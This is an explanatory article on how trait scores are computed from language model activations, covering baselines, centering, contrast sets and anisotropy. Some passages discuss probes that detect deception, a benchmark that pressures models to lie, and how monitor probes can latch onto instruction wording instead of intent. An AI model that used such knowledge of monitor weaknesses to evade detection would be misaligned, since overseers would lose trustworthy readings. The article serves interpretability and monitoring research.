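# Baselines and centering when measuring language model traits from activations

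## How a trait score is computed from activations

People often describe large language models by personality traits, calling one model sycophantic and another cautious. Researchers can test such a description by grading the model's answers or by examining its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. To use activations, they look for a direction in the space of those numbers that separates examples with a trait from examples without it. They then measure how far the activations for a new text lie along that direction, which gives one number per trait, called a trait score.

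A sycophancy score of 2.09 is a comparison that depends on which examples define the direction, which point counts as zero, and what the unit is. Other choices would have produced a different number from the same model and text.

Researchers want trait scores partly for monitoring. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far chat models had moved from their usual assistant character in one turn of a conversation, and found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful replies in the next turn. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, wanted personality profiles, and used activations because questionnaire results change with the wording of the items. Other researchers study AI welfare, meaning whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. *Language Models Act on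 Hidden Valence* (2026) builds directions for pleasant and unpleasant states, and *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) examines whether such findings are evidence that models have anything that works like valence.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, short chunks that are often words or pieces of words. It starts with a fixed list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, from 2020).

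Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the numbers at "bank" can come to reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The other part, a small neural network known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the numbers at each token separately. Neither part overwrites what is already there. Each computes a list of numbers and adds it to the existing one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes it out, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, as

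$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$. The list at layer 20 is therefore the embedding plus everything that layers 1 to 20 have added.

Here, an activation is this list of numbers (a vector) at one layer for one token. Its length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model used in several studies of traits, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per activation. A 200-token answer therefore produces 5,600 activations in that model, or about 20 million numbers, which a trait score reduces to a single number.

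Most of the reduction comes from using a single layer. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) used layer 20 of Qwen 2.5-7B because effects there were stable and easy to interpret. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) used a layer about halfway up each model because earlier work had found middle layers best for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs to change its output. That finding is a stronger reason to steer at the middle layers than to measure there, because the layer where steering has the most effect may not be the layer where measurement is most accurate.

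### From many tokens to one activation

A trait such as sycophancy belongs to a whole answer, but the model computes a separate activation for every token, so the researcher has to pool them. Wu and Henriksson computed the mean over the prompt tokens, the mean over the response tokens, and the activation at the last prompt token, and they used the response mean. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits in open-weight models, also used the response mean, as did Ma and colleagues, who report that it gives a stronger signal than activations from the prompt.

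The case for the last token is that in these models attention only reaches backwards. The final token of a text is the only one whose activation can draw on all of the text, and the final token of a prompt catches the model just before it answers. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* describes a reading of this sort in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A user reports having taken some Tylenol and asks for advice. As the researchers raised the dose in the message to life-threatening levels, the activation along the direction for "afraid" went up and the one for "calm" went down, before the model had written a word of its reply. (The company adds that none of this tells us whether a model feels anything.)

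The score of the mean activation equals the mean of the scores at the individual tokens. Averaging also hides spikes. If one token in a ten-token answer scores 10 and the other nine score 0, the answer scores 1, the same as one that scores 1 at every token. Some studies use both methods. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) uses the last token for emotions and the mean over tokens for traits, with a different model for each, so its emotion and trait scores should probably not be compared.

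The text also does not have to come from the model being studied. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) ran 1,652 pieces of human advice through the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and scored the activations for seven traits. Because Olmo was processing advice that people had written, the scores are not evidence that Olmo itself would be rude or optimistic if asked for advice. When both are expressed as a number, it is easy to confuse a model's disposition, its tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, with the content of the text it is processing.

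### Dot products, cosines and AUC

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, so (1, 2) · (3, 4) = 3 + 8 = 11. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself. If the first of two vectors has length one, their dot product is how far the second extends along the first, with a minus sign if it extends backwards. This signed distance is called a projection, and every trait score is based on it.

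Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Doubling an activation doubles its projection but does not change its cosine similarity. Researchers mostly use cosine similarity to compare directions, as Lu and colleagues did to find which of 240 trait vectors were closest to their assistant direction.

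The AUC is computed from a whole set of scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the trait scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Suppose the texts with the trait score 5 and 3, and the texts without it score 4 and 1. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. Because only the order counts, adding 100 to every score or halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged. A high AUC therefore shows that a direction separates two groups of texts, but gives no reason to think that the direction's zero or unit is meaningful. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for concept directions in image models, also computes a measure that uses distances. This measure is the gap between the two groups' mean scores divided by the spread of scores in the group without the concept. It tracked the AUC so closely that the paper questions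 whether the additional measure is necessary.

### The formula, and where baselines enter it

The general form of a trait score is

$$\text{score}(h) = (h - m) \cdot u$$

where $h$ is the pooled activation, $m$ is the reference mean (an average activation that the researcher subtracts first, a step called centering) and $u$ is the trait direction, scaled to length one. Many studies then divide by a further number, $s$, to get a convenient unit. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, write out all of it: they subtract the mean of a set of reference prompts, project, and divide by the standard deviation of the reference projections. Their direction separates two task instructions instead of two levels of a trait, but the arithmetic is the same.

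Using a projection to measure a trait relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and that the projection onto that direction approximates how strongly the concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts this among the field's unproven hypotheses. The weaker claim that some concepts work this way has decent support, since steering along single directions does change behaviour in the intended way. The survey also lists counterexamples, such as features that spread over several interacting subspaces, so extraversion may not correspond to a single direction.

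Even where the hypothesis holds, the formula contains three baselines.

One baseline is inside the trait direction $u$, which is usually a mean difference: the average activation on examples with the trait, minus the average on a contrast set. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes contrast sets that show the opposite of the trait from those that merely lack it, and notes that the second kind is whatever text the researcher collected for the purpose. Altruistic minus selfish gives a different direction from altruistic minus ordinary. The contrast can also be broad. Lu and colleagues took the average over default responses (what the model writes when no prompt asks for a persona) and subtracted the average over all the characters that their models could fully play.

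The reference mean $m$ sets the zero point of the score. Some studies subtract nothing, which puts zero at the origin of activation space, a point with no special connection to any trait. Sun and Zhang scored altruism this way, using a raw dot product without scaling the direction to length one. Responses under no instruction and responses under instructions to be selfish got similar scores, both negative. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that altruism and selfishness may not lie on one axis. The similarity of the two scores is solid, though limited, evidence, since subtracting a reference mean shifts every score by the same amount. The negative sign is not solid evidence, because with another reference mean both scores could have been positive, and "self-interested by default" would have seemed a less natural explanation. *Neural Transparency* (2025)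 relies more heavily on the sign. It projects the last token of a system prompt, the standing instructions for a chatbot, onto a trait direction without centering, and shows designers a positive result as the trait and a negative one as its opposite.

The scale $s$ is also a baseline, because the unit depends on a chosen reference. *Neural Transparency* divides positive scores by the highest attainable score and negative scores by the size of the lowest, so both ends of the display read 1 even if one side has a much smaller range. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, both the zero and the unit come from the 1,652 human replies. Replies in the paper's "Doomer" class average +0.75 on the impoliteness direction, which is three quarters of a standard deviation above the average human reply in that collection. According to the paper, a positive value is "not an absolute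 level of a psychological trait", and centering does not correct for differences in topic, length or source between the classes.

### A running example

A made-up space with three coordinates is enough to follow the arithmetic. The first coordinate is a common offset, a component that nearly all activations at a layer share whatever the text. The second is the trait and the third is writing style. Real activations do not come with labelled coordinates, which is a large part of the difficulty, but here it helps to see what a score consists of. Four sets of text have these average activations:

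| Text | Common offset | Trait | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses under trait-promoting prompts | 101 | 4 | 4 |
| Responses under trait-opposing prompts | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Default responses | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| Neutral corpus (text chosen to lack the trait) | 98 | 1 | −2 |

With the trait-opposing responses as the contrast set, the mean difference is (101, 4, 4) − (100, 0, 0) = (1, 4, 4). Dividing it by its length, √(1 + 16 + 16) = √33 ≈ 5.745, gives the trait direction, about (0.174, 0.696, 0.696). The promoting prompts changed the writing style as much as the trait, so the direction gives both the same weight. Its cosine similarity with the pure trait axis (0, 1, 0) is only 0.696, an angle of about 46 degrees.

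To score the default responses, take the trait-opposing mean as the reference as well. Centering gives (100, 1, 2) − (100, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 2), and the projection is

$$\frac{0 \times 1 + 1 \times 4 + 2 \times 4}{5.745} = \frac{12}{5.745} \approx 2.09$$

The trait contributes 0.70 of the 2.09 total and writing style contributes 1.39, so two thirds of the "trait score" comes from style. With a real model, the researcher would see only the total. A response at (100, 3, 0), with three times as much of the trait and no change in style, would also score 2.09.

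## Building a trait direction from a difference of means

In the running example, writing style got as much weight as the trait. This can happen with any difference of means, because it includes every way the two sets of text differ on average.

### From prompts to a direction

The researcher starts with a short description of a trait and usually has a language model write the rest of the materials. In *PERSONA* (2026), a system for controlling personality by adding and combining trait vectors, the model writes pairs of system prompts (one to elicit the trait, one to suppress it), questions that could reveal the trait, and a scoring rubric. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* used 40 questions for each of its 53 traits. The system prompts can be blunt. For example, one suppressing prompt in *Neural Transparency* tells the model to respond "with detachment, focusing only on facts".

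The model under study then answers every question under both prompts. Some answers ignore the instruction, so a judge, usually another language model, rates how strongly each one shows the trait. *Neural Transparency* kept only answers rated above 50 under the positive prompt and below 50 under the negative prompt. This removes clear failures, but an answer rated 51 counts as much as one rated 99.

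The researcher then averages the activations within each answer and takes the mean difference between the two sides:

$$v = \frac{1}{n^+}\sum_{i=1}^{n^+} h_i^+ \;-\; \frac{1}{n^-}\sum_{j=1}^{n^-} h_j^-$$

Here $h_i^+$ is the pooled activation for one answer with the trait, $h_j^-$ is the pooled activation for one answer in the contrast set, and $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of answers of each kind.

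*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) skips the averaging within each answer and takes one mean over all the tokens on each side of the contrast. A 300-token answer then has three times the influence of a 100-token answer, so if the model shows a trait mostly in long answers, the two averaging methods will give different directions.

### What cancels and what stays

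To see what the subtraction does, write the activation for answer $i$ as

$$h_i = c + t_i\,a + s_i\,b + e_i$$

where $c$ is a constant that all answers share, $a$ is the trait axis, $t_i$ is how much of the trait the answer shows, $b$ is a style axis, $s_i$ is the answer's position on it, and $e_i$ is everything peculiar to that answer. With bars for averages over each set, the mean difference is

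$$v = (\bar t^+ - \bar t^-)\,a + (\bar s^+ - \bar s^-)\,b + (\bar e^+ - \bar e^-)$$

The constant $c$ cancels. For the same reason, subtracting any fixed vector from all the activations beforehand, such as the mean of a general corpus, would leave $v$ unchanged. In the running example, the shared 100 cancels in (101, 4, 4) − (100, 0, 0), and the 1 left in the first coordinate is a real difference between the sets.

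The last term is noise, and it shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how fast this happens for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from 2023. For most behaviours, a mean difference from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs were enough for 0.95. (Braun drew the smaller sets from the same 500 pairs, which raises these figures somewhat.)

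With a thousand more answers, the researcher would estimate (1, 4, 4) more precisely, but style would still have the same weight as the trait. A stable direction is therefore only evidence that the researcher has enough examples of this particular contrast.

Adding a second pair of sets in which the trait goes with the opposite style can help. If the mean difference for this pair is (1, 4, −4), the average of the two differences is (1, 4, 0), and its cosine similarity with the trait axis is 0.97 instead of 0.70.

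In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They worried that a model might represent "Beijing" and "China" as closely associated, which would correlate with truth in plain statements about cities and with falsehood in negated ones. So they built some directions from plain statements alone and others from plain and negated statements together. To test a direction, they added it to the activations for false statements about Spanish vocabulary and measured how far the model's output moved towards "true". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model rated the false statements true as confidently as it rates true ones.

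In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that adding the negated statements raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85. But when they combined "larger than" statements with "smaller than" statements, the effect fell from 0.71 to 0.26, even though the combined direction classified the Spanish statements more accurately. They called this surprising and did not explain it. Balancing a contrast against one suspected confounder apparently does not guarantee a better direction, though it is still sensible.

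### Pairing

Most recipes put the same questions to the model under both prompts, so that the answers come in pairs. With $n$ complete pairs,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i^+ - h_i^-) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^+ - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^-$$

so the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Shuffling the negative answers among the positive ones would change every individual difference and leave the mean difference exactly as it was.

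Pairing improves the choice of examples. If both sets contain answers to the same questions, they cover the same topics in the same proportions, so the effect of topic mostly cancels in the difference of means.

The judge's filter can upset the balance of topics between the positive and negative answers. For example, if five of ten questions are about medicine and the judge rejects the positive answers to three of those five, then two of the seven remaining positive answers are about medicine, compared with five of the ten negative answers. The trait direction then points slightly away from medicine. Dropping both answers to a question whenever one fails would keep the topics balanced but leave less data.

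Shared questions help less with length, since a flattering answer may run longer than a blunt answer to the same question. A stricter method is to give both sides the same answer, so that length and wording match exactly. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) did this for deception. It presented the same factual sentence as the model's reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. It also discarded the last five tokens, so that most of the activations would come from before the sentence turned out true or false. However, the model wrote none of these sentences, so the activations show how it processes text under an instruction to deceive, which may differ from how it processes a lie of its own.

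When the positive and negative sets share no questions, researchers can pair activations afterwards. Hiramatsu and colleagues match each positive activation with the most similar negative one in the same batch to break a mean difference into components. One negative activation can be matched with several positive ones, so the equation above no longer holds. The average of the paired differences is instead the positive mean minus a weighted negative mean, with each negative activation weighted by how often it is matched.

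### What the contrast set makes the direction stand for

The table below shows three directions built from the running example. They use the same trait-promoting responses and differ only in the contrast set. The last two columns give the scores of two responses along each direction, always with (100, 0, 0) as the reference mean.

| Contrast set | Mean difference | Cosine with trait axis | Score of (100, 3, 0) | Score of (100, 1, 2) |
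|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait-opposing responses | (1, 4, 4) | 0.70 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| Default responses | (1, 3, 2) | 0.80 | 2.41 | 1.87 |
| Neutral corpus | (3, 3, 6) | 0.41 | 1.22 | 2.04 |

The first response, which has more of the trait, scores higher with default responses as the contrast set, the same with trait-opposing responses, and lower with the neutral corpus. Yet the three directions have cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.98 with one another, and a researcher who compared only the directions might well have called them interchangeable. (Default responses do best here because I gave them a style closer to that of the trait-promoting responses. Other made-up numbers would give another winner.)

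When the contrast set shows the opposite trait, the direction runs from one instructed behavior to another, for instance from flattery to harshness. The gap between the two sets is large, so noise matters less. The method also assumes that the trait and its opposite lie on one line, which Sun and Zhang's altruism scores gave some reason to doubt.

If the contrast set is the model's default responses, the direction represents a departure from its usual behaviour. Only the trait side then has a persona instruction, so the direction also includes whatever changes when the model plays any role. Giving the contrast side a neutral instruction, such as one to answer as a helpful assistant, should cancel much of that effect.

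Researchers who study many concepts at once can contrast each one with the average of all the others. With twenty emotions, this cancels what the emotional texts have in common, so the direction for fear represents what distinguishes fear from the other nineteen. The direction therefore depends on which emotions are included. Adding dread and panic would move the average towards fear and change the direction for fear, even if the fearful texts stayed the same.

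Studies of introspection use unrelated words as the baseline. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests whether a model notices when researchers add a concept's vector to its activations. It uses 500 concepts, such as "bread" and "justice", and follows Lindsey (2025) in subtracting the mean activation over 100 baseline words from each concept's activation. The vector for "bread" therefore represents whatever distinguishes bread from an average word, which can include more than bread itself. In the open model Gemma 3 27B, the main axis of variation among the 500 vectors lined up almost exactly (cosine 0.97) with the difference between concepts the model tended to detect and those it tended to miss. One end of that difference promoted words like "facts" and the other promoted words like "confused", so it may be related to certainty.

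General text is the loosest contrast. Hiramatsu and colleagues subtracted activations on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, from activations on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, expecting generic assistant behaviour to cancel. They then steered Qwen 2.5-7B with the result on 128 unrelated instructions and asked a judge to name the main concept in each answer. The concepts included immune signalling, mouse models and scientific studies, a mixture of subject matter and framing. A contrast between unsafe and safe answers was instead too narrow at one layer of the same model, where the supposedly general "unsafe" vector mostly produced talk of cyberattacks.

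### Other ways to compute the direction

Marks and Tegmark introduced the name "mass-mean probing" for using a difference of means as a classifier. The method remains common. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies it to 25 models and lists truthfulness, plausibility and political orientation among its earlier uses. Other methods can produce very different directions from similar activations.

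Some researchers use the first principal component of the paired differences, which is the axis along which they vary most. Suppose two pairs differ by (2, 3) and (2, −3) in trait and style. Their mean is (2, 0), which is pure trait, but the axis of largest variation is style because 3² + 3² is more than 2² + 2². If the researcher first subtracts the mean from the differences, as standard principal component analysis does, the differences become (0, 3) and (0, −3), which contain no trait component.

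The direction along which activations vary most is sometimes the one of interest. Lu and colleagues found that the leading component across many characters measured how assistant-like the model was. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated along the top two components, but only in datasets with little other variation. When they read the activation at the last word instead of the final punctuation mark, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, such as all those ending in "China".

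**Regression on graded scores.** Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, replaced the two sets with a scale. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano, and explain its answers. The explanations became character descriptions, which they put in the system prompt while the model responded to ten ordinary instructions. For each of five traits, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and fitted

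$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where $s$ is the trait score, $w$ is the direction and $b$ is a constant. There is no contrast set any more. The whole cast of characters takes its place, and a character with the average activation gets the average score.

The regression directions also separated adjectives that go with a trait from adjectives that go against it, though the regression had not used these adjectives. The axes of largest variance were almost at right angles to the regression directions at the last token, and the axes for different traits tended to point the same way. One weakness of the regression is that ten five-point items per trait allow only 41 different scores, while $w$ has thousands of entries. Many directions therefore fit the data equally well, and the fitting procedure determines which one is chosen.

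**Logistic regression** finds the weights that best predict which set an activation came from. It often classifies well but can miss the direction of the concept itself. Marks and Tegmark explain that if another feature overlaps with truth and varies within the dataset, the classifier tilts away from that feature to reduce interference. In LLaMA-2-13B, with plain city statements as training data, the logistic direction had an effect of 0.13 on false statements, compared with 0.77 for the mean difference, although the two classified the test statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the effects were nearly equal, at 0.55 for the logistic direction and 0.58 for the mean difference.

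**Correction by the inverse covariance.** The tilt can also be deliberate. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method, multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of activations within each set:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\bar h^+ - \bar h^-)$$

The correction gives less weight to directions that vary a lot within the sets. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* that it changes nothing when activations scatter evenly in all directions. They also note that a mean difference misses any axis on which the two sets have the same mean, even if their scores differ. For example, if half the texts with a trait score +5 along some axis, the other half score −5, and the texts without the trait all score 0, both means are 0 and the axis drops out.

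### Describing a signal and reading it out

Brain researchers had met the same problem earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the brain signal is to subtract the second sensor's reading from the first's. This means weights of (1, −1), so the second sensor has a large weight even though it records none of the brain signal.

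They call the weights that recover a signal a filter, and the description of where the signal shows up a pattern. Here the pattern is (1, 0). In a second example, two conditions differ by (3, 0) on average, and the noise in the two channels is correlated, with

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying (3, 0) by the inverse of this matrix gives weights in the ratio 1 to 2, so the channel without any signal gets twice the weight of the other. The weighted sum has a correlation of 0.92 with the true condition, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. Haufe and colleagues convert a filter $w$ back to a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance of all the data, $\Sigma_x$. Here the result, $\Sigma_x w$, points along (1, 0) again.

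A mean difference is a pattern, and the corrected version is a filter. A trait score is a readout, which is a reason to use the filter, but the correction does not separate a trait from a confounder. It gives more weight to whichever coordinate varies less within the sets. In the running example, the mean difference in trait and style coordinates is (4, 4). If the variance within each set is 1 for the trait and 4 for style, the corrected direction is (4, 1), which is mostly trait. If the variances are swapped, it is (1, 4), which is mostly style.

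Correcting for covariance also ties the direction to the text used to estimate that covariance. Marks and Tegmark applied the correction only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements, and otherwise used the plain mean difference. When trait scores are computed for new conversations, those conversations nearly always come from a different dataset than the training text.

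$\Sigma$ is also hard to estimate. For Qwen 2.5-7B, it has about 6.4 million distinct entries, too many to determine from a few hundred answers. Pham and colleagues add a constant to the diagonal to make the matrix invertible, but the result then depends on the constant's size.

Small samples can also make filters look better than they are. For behaviours that were hard to steer, Braun found that positive and negative activations overlapped along the mean difference but separated completely along the discriminant direction. Braun fitted that direction to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and then plotted the same 1,000 activations. With more dimensions than points, a linear boundary can nearly always separate two groups, even when the labels are random. The plain mean difference seems the safer default for scoring new text unless the researcher can test the filter on examples that weren't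 used to fit it.

### How much the contrast matters in practice

The most direct measurement comes from Natarajan and colleagues, who trained 2,000 probes (classifiers that read activations) to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B. They varied the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the factual sentences, the layer and the tokens used. They then scored each probe by its AUC on held-out responses and measured how much of the variation in AUC each choice explained.

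| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual sentences | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token selection | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They compared only three layers in Gemma, all from the middle of the model onwards, but their instruction pairs ranged from white lies to forgery. A study with one kind of lie and every layer would have produced a different split. Still, the ranking seems unlikely to be an accident, because it was the same in a second, much larger model.

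The choice of instruction pair can greatly change a probe's result on a single test. MASK is a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. On one part of it, a probe from the generic pair ("Pretend you are an honest person" and the same instruction with "deceptive") had an AUC of 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. A probe from instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697. Over ten datasets, the generic pair had an average AUC of 0.689, the best single pair 0.721, and the best pair for each dataset 0.797. The last figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

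Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, since changing the instruction matters and changing the facts hardly does. The algebra allows a less interesting explanation. Both sides contain the same sentences, so the instruction is the only systematic difference between them, and anything it adds to the activations goes into the probe, including traces of its wording. (These probes also raise false alarms on fiction, which fits either account.)

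The persona the model has during extraction also matters. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) extracted the same traits under different prompted personas and found that the directions, including the one for assertiveness, differed materially between personas. These differences were accompanied by differences in how well steering and probes worked.

This is surprising because a persona prompt that appears on both sides of the contrast should cancel if it only shifts every activation by the same amount. The changed directions mean that the persona and the trait interact. The model may represent assertiveness differently in each role, or the directions may reflect the different sentences that an assertive pirate and an assertive librarian write. Either way, a direction from the default assistant may work less well once a model has drifted away from that character,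 which is when monitoring would be most useful.

Braun's thesis suggests computing the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the mean of all the differences, a check that needs no new data. The thesis uses 36 datasets, each with multiple-choice questions about one behaviour, such as whether the model would take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each behaviour, Braun built a vector from 250 questions with the two answers filled in, then steered the model on 500 others. Behaviours with higher similarity were easier to steer, and steering shifted the model the wrong way on fewer of their questions. The share of questions where this happened ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

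High agreement among the differences can also come from the prompts. If every positive example begins with the same instruction, that instruction adds the same component to every difference, and the differences will agree whether or not they contain the trait. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours with seven kinds of prompt, some of which added an instruction or worked examples. Agreement rose sharply with the added material, but no kind of prompt produced vectors that steered clearly better than the rest.

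The seven kinds of prompt gave vectors with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, partly because Braun read some activations at the answer and others just before it. The vectors still steered about equally well, which fits a result in *PERSONA*, where steering still worked well when small open models wrote the prompts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which follows four traits including sycophancy and humour, leaves open how much its vectors would change with a broader set of prompts. Such changes may not matter much for steering, since many different vectors can push a model towards the same behaviour. They matter more for measurement, because two vectors that steer equally well can still rank the same two answers in opposite order.

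## The offset shared by all activations and what centering removes

A mean difference cancels whatever all the activations have in common. In the running example, this common offset is about 100, while the trait ranges from 0 to 4. In many real models, the offset is also the largest part of an activation. The offset matters when a researcher uses an average activation by itself or compares two activations by the angle between them.

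### Measuring anisotropy

If activations were isotropic, meaning spread evenly over all directions, two of them from unrelated texts would have a cosine similarity near 0. With 3,584 coordinates, as in Qwen 2.5-7B, about 95% of random pairs would fall between −0.033 and 0.033. Anisotropy is an uneven spread over directions, which gives two random vectors a cosine similarity well above 0.

The usual correction comes from work on static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. Mu and Viswanath (2018) subtracted the average of all the word vectors from each one, then removed the few directions along which the results varied most. The corrected vectors did better on several language tasks.

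Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, looked for the same problem in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, three early language models that do process context. For each layer, Ethayarajh sampled 1,000 word occurrences at random and averaged the cosine similarities between them. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer.

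A raw cosine is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose the same word in two different sentences has a cosine similarity of 0.95, while two random words average 0.99. The two uses of the word are then less similar than an average random pair. Ethayarajh subtracted each layer's random-word average from every similarity measured in that layer. After this adjustment, two words from the same GPT-2 sentence were no more similar than two words picked at random.

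Newer models need the correction too. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports high cosines between unrelated questions in every model tested, and above 0.90 in several Qwen models. The paper rescales each cosine by the room left above the baseline $\mu$:

$$\text{adjusted similarity} = \frac{\cos - \mu}{1 - \mu}$$

Rescaling a cosine against its baseline can give a different impression from subtracting the baseline. If two models both show a cosine of 0.95, with baselines of 0.90 and 0.60, subtraction leaves 0.05 and 0.35, a sevenfold gap. Rescaling divides each difference by 1 minus the baseline, which gives 0.50 and 0.875.

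A little algebra connects these baselines to the common offset. Write each activation as $c + d$, where $c$ is the offset and $d$ is a deviation that averages to zero and is about $r$ times as long as $c$. For unrelated texts the deviations contribute little to the dot product, so

$$\cos \approx \frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2 + \lVert d\rVert^2} = \frac{1}{1 + r^2}$$

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports both lengths. In GPT-2, the length of the overall average activation grows from 35 to 379 across the layers. The typical deviation is about 0.8 times as long as this average in the early and middle layers and 0.3 times as long in the last. Under the formula, these ratios give cosines of 0.61 and 0.92, close to what Ethayarajh found. The match is rough because the deviations are measured on each token's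 average over all its uses, which hides variation between contexts. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, a newer model, the ratio is 0.6 to 0.7, which implies a cosine of about 0.7.

Another common measure is the length of the average activation divided by the average length of the activations. This ratio is close to 1 when one shared direction dominates, and its square should roughly equal the average cosine. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses it alongside the random-pair cosine. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a model represents demographic groups, the ratio over 169 groups was 0.950, which squares to 0.90, and the median cosine between groups at layer 17 was also 0.90.

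The activations in the running example have cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another, which is higher than in the middle layers of most models.

### The few coordinates that dominate cosine similarity

The common offset can be concentrated in a few coordinates. A cosine is a sum of one term per coordinate, so each coordinate's share is easy to compute. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, computed these shares for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In GPT-2's last layer, one coordinate out of 768 accounted for 76% of the average cosine, and three accounted for 97%. In two layers of XLNet, another early model, a single coordinate accounted for 99% or more. In the static embeddings they tested, the largest share for any one coordinate was about 10%.

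A dominant coordinate that is large and nearly constant pushes every cosine towards 1, and centering removes this effect. But if a dominant coordinate varies a lot from token to token, it determines which pairs look similar even after centering. To see how much this second kind matters, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the dominant coordinates and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. After they deleted one coordinate in BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% after one deletion and 23% after three.

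Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero one at a time and found that those that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT. The dominant coordinates correlated strongly with punctuation and with a token's position in the text. Both are plausible dataset artifacts in a trait study, since flattering answers may well be longer and contain more exclamation marks.

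To fix this, they standardised the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and then dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines between standardised activations agreed better with human judgments of word similarity. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks coordinates that vary too much, which centering can't do.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested how much this matters across nineteen text encoders, which are models that turn a sentence into a vector. The paper compared cosine similarity with eighteen other measures on seven datasets of sentence pairs, checking each measure against labels of how closely the sentences were related. It calls an encoder crowded if one coordinate holds more than 1% of the total variance. In GPT-2, one coordinate holds 41%, and the cosine between two random sentences averages 0.996.

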